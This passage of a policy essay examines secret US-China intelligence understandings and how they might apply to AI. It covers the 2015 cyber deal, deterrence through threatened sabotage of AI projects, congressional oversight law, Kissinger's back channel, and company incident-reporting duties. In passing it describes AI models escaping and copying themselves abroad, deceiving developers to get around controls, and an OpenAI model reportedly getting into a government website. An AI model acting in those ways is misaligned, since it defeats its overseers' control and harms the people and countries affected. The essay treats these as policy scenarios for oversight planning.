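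The United States applied pressure first. It had indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for hacking American companies, and in August 2015 newspapers reported that it was preparing sanctions. Before his own visit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official who oversaw the police and the MSS, to Washington for several days of talks. Xi did not have to admit wrongdoing, since China had always denied stealing commercial secrets, and Obama gave up little because Washington maintained that it spied only for national security.

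The bargain did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year the US government had discovered the theft of its personnel records on more than 21 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, gives the best-known figures on what happened next. FireEye examined 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 networks they had broken into since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

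The promise cannot explain all of this, because the fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye suggested other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Public exposure and the American indictments had made the old methods more embarrassing. According to Reuters, the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the two governments prepared for Xi's visit, which would fit the threat of sanctions better than the announcement. Or the hackers may have become harder to catch, since the MSS was taking over work from less careful military units and FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw.

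Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to hack into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. The attempts failed, and nobody could say whether their purpose was commercial, but they suggest the promise did not take effect immediately.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside the MSS to steal from at least 45 American technology companies and government agencies over more than a decade, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that China had violated its commitment. China denied the accusations. The trade war had begun by then, which gave Washington a new reason to publicise breaches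 and left Beijing with less reason to avoid them.

A spoken promise backed by a threat of sanctions probably contributed to a real but temporary reduction in one kind of spying. Each side could catch some of the other's breaches, as the repeated game requires.

The same rule would be hard to apply to AI because it depends on why the thief wants the secret. A turbine design stolen for a manufacturer is clearly commercial, but a stolen AI model could help a company write software and help an army plan cyberattacks, and the MSS could always say it had taken the model for military use. A ban on stealing any model's weights would be simpler and closer to the all-or-nothing limits Schelling recommended. But it would give more protection to the country with the better models, so Beijing would probably want something in return. It would also forbid American services from taking Chinese models they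 might badly want to examine.

### What a Chinese diplomat said in Geneva

The 2015 understanding did not cover intrusions meant for sabotage. American officials have accused China of breaking into the networks of ports, water utilities and other civilian services so that it could disrupt them in a war. Microsoft named the campaign Volt Typhoon. China publicly denies responsibility.

In December 2024, American and Chinese officials discussed these intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported the following April that the Americans had told the Chinese officials that such activity could look like an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, replied by linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible, but most of the roughly dozen Americans present took his words as a tacit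 admission and a warning about Taiwan.

The account comes from former American officials, and no transcript is public. An indirect remark can also change meaning in translation. If the Americans understood Wang correctly, the meeting served the purpose of private contact by letting him hint at something his government would never say publicly. But a hint that China could damage American infrastructure is a threat, and there is no sign that either side offered to hold back. The participants were mainly diplomats and policy officials, so the meeting is also poor evidence for leaving such conversations to spies.

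### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think that threats of this kind could keep AI development within bounds. The most developed version is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning runs as follows:

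1. A state that was first to build AI far more capable than humans could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger them all.
2. Its rivals would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would not wait to see which one they got.
3. They would follow the project through espionage and, if it looked like a bid for dominance, disable it. They could begin with hidden interference and go as far as open attack.
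4. Knowing this, the leading state would not make the bid.

No one has to sign anything, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond to different projects and by building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance is worth 100 to the leading state and a ruined project is a loss of 10. If p is the chance that the project escapes sabotage, a bid for dominance is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above about 9 percent. To deter it, rivals would have to stop more than nine bids in ten. If a failed bid also led to a conflict that added 90 to the loss, the bid would be worthwhile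 only when p was above 50 percent. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from fear of a wider conflict, and that fear is also the main objection to the scheme.

Stuxnet offers a little evidence about how much sabotage alone can achieve. Around 2010 this covert operation, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The resulting delay may have been useful, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A state convinced that superintelligence would decide its future might be at least as stubborn.

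### Objections and replies

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could follow a rival's progress well enough. Counting chips and data centres may miss an advance in software, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the leading projects are large and prone to leaks, with enormous data centres and many employees who know what is going on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* partly agrees with them. It judges that visibility is probably high as long as leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

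Even good spies would make enough mistakes to matter. Suppose 20 large projects are under way and only one is a bid for dominance. A service that recognises a real bid 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspects an innocent project 10 percent of the time will raise, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and acting on a false one would mean attacking a rival that had kept within the limit.

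It is also unclear what the limit would be. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), contrast a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, with an AI project that gradually grows more dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all AI research and improve themselves without people. They add that nuclear deterrence also tolerated some vagueness, and that governments could use talks to make the limit clearer. Full automation could be hard to identify, because companies hand over research one task at a time and a developer could keep a few people nominally in charge. American and Chinese officials, judging separately, would probably disagree about when research had become fully automated. If they had to settle the definition in talks, the scheme would no longer be wholly tacit.

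The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can keep the peace by waiting because it can retaliate after an attack, but a government that fears a rival's AI must act before the project succeeds, which gives it a reason to strike early. The target could also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war in such a standoff as high, as it does for an American race for dominance.

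Defenders of the scheme reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone endorses it. A state that believed its survival was at stake would consider sabotage anyway, and a set of graduated responses that both sides understood would be safer than improvisation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the leading power could pursue superintelligence unopposed. It is less persuasive if rivals do not believe that superintelligence is near or decisive, because open threats could then create a confrontation that would not otherwise occur.

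### Would better security blind the spies?

The scheme also conflicts with efforts to prevent theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of protection. A developer at the third level can probably keep out criminal syndicates. One at the fourth can probably resist routine operations by leading foreign services, and one at the fifth can probably resist even the top-priority operations of the most capable services.

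Deterrence by sabotage works best when security is at about the third level. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, it has to be strong enough to stop non-state thieves but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Developers have no obvious reason to stop there. Fear of the MSS pushes American companies towards the higher levels, and the White House memorandum on distillation called for government agencies and AI companies to coordinate their defences. If those defences also kept out Chinese spies, Beijing would know less about American projects and might assume the worst. It could also conclude that its only option was an open attack.

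A developer could in principle guard a model's weights more closely than information about the project. A government does not need a copy of a model to learn roughly how large it is or how far its makers have automated their research, since a talkative employee might reveal enough. But threatening to disable the project takes more access than watching it, and an intruder with that much access may also be able to copy the model. A company that found foreign officers inside its network could not easily tell whether they had come to watch, steal or prepare for sabotage, and assurances from the officers' service would not settle the question.

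The two governments could reduce the conflict by showing each other some of what their spies now look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining the countries' intelligence gathering with reporting rules, whistleblower protections, and inspectors with continuous access to monitored data centres. Developers could then protect their weights from theft by anyone, while the rival government could still check how they were using their chips. But inspectors can enter a data centre only if its government agrees, and both governments would need to put in writing what the inspectors may see.

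## Law and oversight: what secret coordination costs in accountability

The US Congress would probably see written rules for inspecting data centres in some form, but only a few legislators might learn of a private understanding between the CIA and the MSS, and the public might never hear of it. What Congress learns depends on who made the arrangement, whether it is legally binding and whether anyone wrote it down.

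### Whom American officials must tell

Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun, but does not need the committees' approval to start them.

The heads of the intelligence agencies have a similar duty, but the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* lets them take account of the need to protect sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". A CIA director could easily put a promise to the MSS in that category and tell the committees very little about it.

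The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets stricter rules for covert action. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally has to report it to both committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight members of Congress, whom the Congressional Research Service (2019) calls the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Within 180 days, the president must either let the other committee members see the finding or explain in writing why not.

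A secret meeting with a rival service would probably not count as covert action, because the legal definition excludes "traditional diplomatic" activities. If the CIA's director quietly asked the MSS to shut down a runaway AI system, government lawyers could call that diplomacy. The general duty to inform the congressional intelligence committees would still apply, but nobody would have to write a finding or justify the secrecy again after 180 days.

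Another law, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements. Congress passed it after discovering that presidents had made military agreements without its knowledge. In 2022 Congress extended the act to non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy or that a leader of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing.

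Informal understandings made by the intelligence services are exempt from this duty. The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* excludes any non-binding instrument that officials sign, bring into operation or implement under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The exclusion applies even if a committee leader has asked for the text. Because it depends on the legal authority used, it might also cover an understanding that diplomats negotiated but the CIA carried out.

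Before making a binding promise to the MSS, even a spoken one, the CIA would have to consult the secretary of state. The State Department would then have to put the promise in writing and send it to Congress, in a classified annex if necessary. An official who wanted to hide the promise from the State Department and the foreign affairs committees would therefore have a reason to make it non-binding and leave it to the CIA.

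| What American officials do | What the foreign affairs committees get | What the intelligence committees get |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA makes a binding agreement with the MSS | The text | Notice of it |
| The CIA reaches an informal understanding with the MSS | Nothing | Notice, perhaps with few details |
| The State Department reaches a significant written understanding with China's foreign ministry | The text | Nothing, unless it involves intelligence activities |
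| The president reaches a spoken, non-binding understanding with Xi | Unclear | Nothing, unless it involves intelligence activities |
| The CIA stops an operation in the hope that the MSS will do the same | Nothing | Probably notice, if the operation was significant |

The law requires officials to write down oral agreements only when they are binding, so it is unclear about spoken understandings. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) suggests that Congress could clarify this. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. The legal gap matters in this case because neither government has published a text.

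The September incident channel has a published text, and the State Department could not easily argue that it is unimportant to relations with China. Reporting it would also follow precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department has already reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI and a memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026.

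### How well the reporting works

Even when the law clearly applies, Congress often learns about agreements late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 311 agreements and non-binding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the deadline for publishing texts about half the time.

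Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, blames poor compliance on weak incentives, because officials build careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting them is thankless paperwork. Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, thinks compliance has worsened since the period GAO studied. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, has sued over missing and late texts, and in August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. But such a lawsuit cannot force the department to publish classified agreements or instruments that the law exempts.

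Nobody outside the government knows how many informal understandings the intelligence exemption covers, but the Pentagon's share gives some idea of the scale. In Just Security's *Congress Mandates Sweeping Transparency Reforms for International Agreements*, the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway report that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements after the three sued for its records. That number suggests that the exemption keeps the foreign affairs committees from seeing most of the government's non-binding agreements, though many of the Pentagon's probably concern routine matters such as training and supplies rather than secret bargains with rivals.

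### Britain and China

Britain gives its legislators less access than the United States does. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can generally examine an operation only after it has ended, unless the prime minister asks it to look sooner or the services volunteer the information. The prime minister sees the committee's reports first and can remove sensitive passages. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. Ministers must put treaties before Parliament, but not memoranda of understanding, so they could keep an informal bargain with the MSS secret from nearly all of Parliament.

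In China, the MSS answers to the Communist Party's leadership, and Xi chairs the party's National Security Commission. The legislature has no committee known to inspect the ministry's operations. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires the services to supervise their own staff and lets citizens complain about abuses, but it created no independent body to investigate them. Party inspectors do punish officers. Ma Jian, a former vice minister of state security, was sentenced to life in prison for corruption in 2018.

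Xi's control over the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can make its promises reliable for as long as he wants to keep them, but no independent body would report a breach. A secret bargain could therefore leave most members of Congress unaware of what both sides had promised, while Xi knew all of it.

### Kissinger's private negotiation

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to the SALT agreements of 1972, President Nixon hid a separate negotiation from the US delegation. The formal talks began in Helsinki in November 1969 and soon reached an impasse because the Soviet Union wanted to limit only missile defences, while the United States also wanted to limit offensive missiles.

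On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, privately offered Dobrynin a compromise that combined a treaty on missile defences with a freeze on building new long-range land-based missiles. In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret recordings to show how he and Kissinger hid this channel from the secretaries of state and defence and from Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation.

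In May, Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, began describing similar terms to him. Smith thought this was a new Soviet proposal and reported it to Washington, which would now have to reply formally to something very close to its own offer. On 11 May, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he could not explain this to his colleagues "because no one knows I have talked with you", according to a transcript published by the Office of the Historian.

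Dobrynin replied that Semenov had no authority to make the proposal and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing about the private talks. But Arms Control Wonk (2012) says that Soviet negotiators did know about the channel and sometimes used this knowledge to seek better terms. If so, they knew more about the American position than the American delegation did.

The channel also left technical problems for others to fix. Kissinger had not made clear in 1971 whether the freeze would include missiles on submarines, and the Americans had to negotiate over them again the next year. In the final stage, he asked Smith for urgent advice on how to count missiles on old diesel submarines. Smith suggested some conditions but warned that they were only the best he could do in the time available. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, Kissinger had negotiated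 in Moscow without technical experts or members of the delegation, and at key moments without an American interpreter.

Nixon had domestic reasons for secrecy too. He wanted the credit for an agreement and feared that the State Department would take it. In February 1971 he mentioned to his secretary of state, William Rogers, "writing a letter or something," and later cited this vague remark as proof that he had consulted Rogers.

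The channel broke the impasse, and the two governments announced the compromise on 20 May 1971. In an interview with the National Security Archive, Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, said the delegations could probably have reached a similar result if their governments had let them explore the same ideas. Nobody can test this. Nixon and Kissinger also had some reason to worry about leaks, since the press had already learned about the main disagreements within the government.

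Kissinger also had little supervision. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he recalls helping to design his own instructions and says Nixon was not interested in the technical details of the talks. If a CIA director agreed with the MSS on what counts as a dangerous AI model without consulting CAISI, there would be a similar risk that nobody with the necessary expertise had checked the terms.

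Congress did at least judge the results. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences. Both chambers approved the freeze but asked that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Legislators could not judge an AI bargain that remained secret.

### When the CIA becomes a negotiator

Intelligence diplomacy can weaken a foreign ministry even if every message is delivered accurately. Douglas London, the former CIA officer who met secretly with Libya's intelligence chief, writes in Just Security that some of his friends at the State Department worry about losing influence. If foreign leaders get used to dealing with the CIA's director, they may see less reason to talk to an ambassador or even the secretary of state. Supporting the director's trips also leaves CIA staff less time for espionage and analysis.

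London's most serious concern is that the CIA might lose its neutrality. The agency is supposed to tell the president whether a policy is working, which is harder when its own director negotiated it. Suppose the director had persuaded the MSS to promise not to steal American model weights, and CIA analysts then found weak evidence of a theft. Reporting it would embarrass their director and might end a useful relationship, so they could be tempted to wait for stronger evidence. Critics accused the CIA of a similar bias when it became less willing to accept Soviet defectors.

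These are the worries of an experienced officer and his colleagues, and nobody has measured how often they come true. London also thinks the CIA has sometimes been crucial to quiet talks, and he wants intelligence diplomacy to complement diplomats' work. Shapiro makes a stronger case for it in *Letter from Washington*. American and Russian diplomats barely spoke after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while the intelligence channels apparently stayed open. Intelligence officers can also meet a hostile group without seeming to recognise it as a government.

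That last advantage matters less with China, which the United States already recognises. To reduce the conflict of interest, the president could have analysts from another agency judge whether China was keeping any promise the CIA had negotiated. A State Department official could also attend the talks.

### What an AI company may have to report anyway

A secret arrangement on AI incidents would need help from private companies, which have their own legal duties. A government might ask a developer to say nothing about an escaped model while officials spoke to Beijing, but laws in California or the European Union could require the developer to report the escape elsewhere.

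California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state keeps individual reports out of public records but must publish anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027.

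California's definition leaves out many incidents that would interest an intelligence service. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably not have had to report that its model got into the Australian government website, since nobody was hurt.

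The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
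| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An American company might therefore have to report a theft to Brussels within five days, even if it could legally keep the theft from California. An informal request from Washington would not cancel the company's reporting duties in either place. A classified federal order might override California law, though a court might have to decide that. It would not release the company from its obligations in Europe. Washington and Beijing could not count on keeping the incident secret, even if they kept their conversation private.

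These rules also have gaps. The EU act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, and both sets of rules depend on the company recognising the incident and reporting it honestly. Officials who receive a report must generally protect confidential information, so the public may not learn what was reported.

### Allies, affected countries and the public

A secret bargain may harm allies who had no part in it. Nobody told the Turkish government about Robert Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, and most senior American officials did not know about it either. McGeorge Bundy, who did know, later wrote that the secrecy had misled colleagues, allies and later leaders into believing that firmness alone had ended the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who believe this may take greater risks in a later crisis.

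An AI bargain could affect other countries more directly. An escaped American model might copy itself onto computers in Brazil or India while Washington and Beijing discussed it privately. Those countries could not disconnect the machines if nobody warned them. If the two governments had agreed to keep all such messages between themselves, they would have to break that agreement to warn anyone else.

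The public also has an interest in what its government gives up. A president might secretly agree to stop certain spying operations, or to ask American companies to delay a model, in return for a Chinese promise about model theft. Voters might approve of that exchange if they knew about it, but they could not judge it while it was secret, and companies might not know why officials were asking them to wait.

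### What secrecy can protect

Some of this secrecy is justified for a time, even though it reduces accountability. Publishing how the United States detected an escaped model could reveal a spy or a break-in to a Chinese network. News of a flaw in banking software could help criminals exploit it before engineers fix it. Carson's work on limited wars suggests that leaders may also find it easier to hold back if the public is not demanding a response.

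Legislators with access to classified information can oversee secret activities by questioning officials without publishing the answers. How well this works depends on what they learn and whether they can get expert help. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly assess a secret NSA surveillance programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff. A legislator in a closed briefing on AI would have the same difficulty.

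Presidents have also kept Congress uninformed. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan authorised secret arms sales to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon, and ordered the CIA not to tell the intelligence committees. The committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the contacts. In 1991 Congress required written findings for covert action and barred presidents from approving operations after they had taken place. But a president who gives no advance notice still only has to inform the committees "in a timely fashion", and the law sets no fixed number of days.

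### Remedies

Closed briefings would help more if every member of the intelligence committees attended, along with a few staff who understood AI. Congress could require notice of any understanding with a rival service within a few days, and apply the 180-day rule for covert action to any decision to tell only eight leaders. It could also give the leaders of the foreign affairs committees access to this information, since their committees would otherwise receive none. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, but the secret is already at some risk if four or five agencies and an AI company know it.

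Written records would prevent some disputes about who promised what. Usdin notes that Robert Kennedy took no notes of his meetings with Bolshakov. Kissinger and Dobrynin both kept records, which the American and Russian governments later published together. Their accounts differ in places; for example, Kissinger recalls more Soviet concern about China than Dobrynin's reports contain. With even an agreed one-page summary of each meeting, a new president would not have to rely only on a predecessor's memory.

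Expiry dates force officials to justify an arrangement again, and some evidence suggests they work when combined with independent review. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body with access to classified files, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. On 2 June 2015, the day after the law behind the bulk collection lapsed, Congress voted to end it.

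This success came late, after judges and the intelligence committees had been reviewing the programme in secret for years. The board's inquiry followed a leak by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The board has also proved easy to weaken. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to take most official decisions. A review body for AI understandings would need its own technical staff and legal protection for its members.

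American financial regulation offers a useful precedent for delayed publication. A 2023 rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can postpone disclosure in writing for 30 days if it would endanger national security or public safety, and can then renew the delay for limited periods. In 2024, the Justice Department approved two delays for AT&T before the company disclosed in July that its customers' call records had been stolen. Congress could adopt similar rules for AI incidents, so that secrecy would end unless an official kept justifying it.

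Some proposals suit permanent arrangements better than emergencies. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, recommends cutting off money for agreements that officials report late, unless Congress votes to restore it. Congress did withhold money in 1988–89 and 2005–07, but the penalty was weak because the restriction ended as soon as Congress received an agreement's text. Nixon also favours making some agreements wait until Congress has had time to examine them. That delay would be reasonable for a new incident channel but not for a warning about an AI system that is already spreading.

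The two governments could avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and accountability by publishing the rules of a channel and keeping only its messages confidential, much as the American and Soviet navies did with INCSEA. The published rules could state which AI incidents require a warning, who receives it and when the governments must tell other countries about the danger. Congress could review the messages in closed session, and the governments could publish a summary once the systems were secure.
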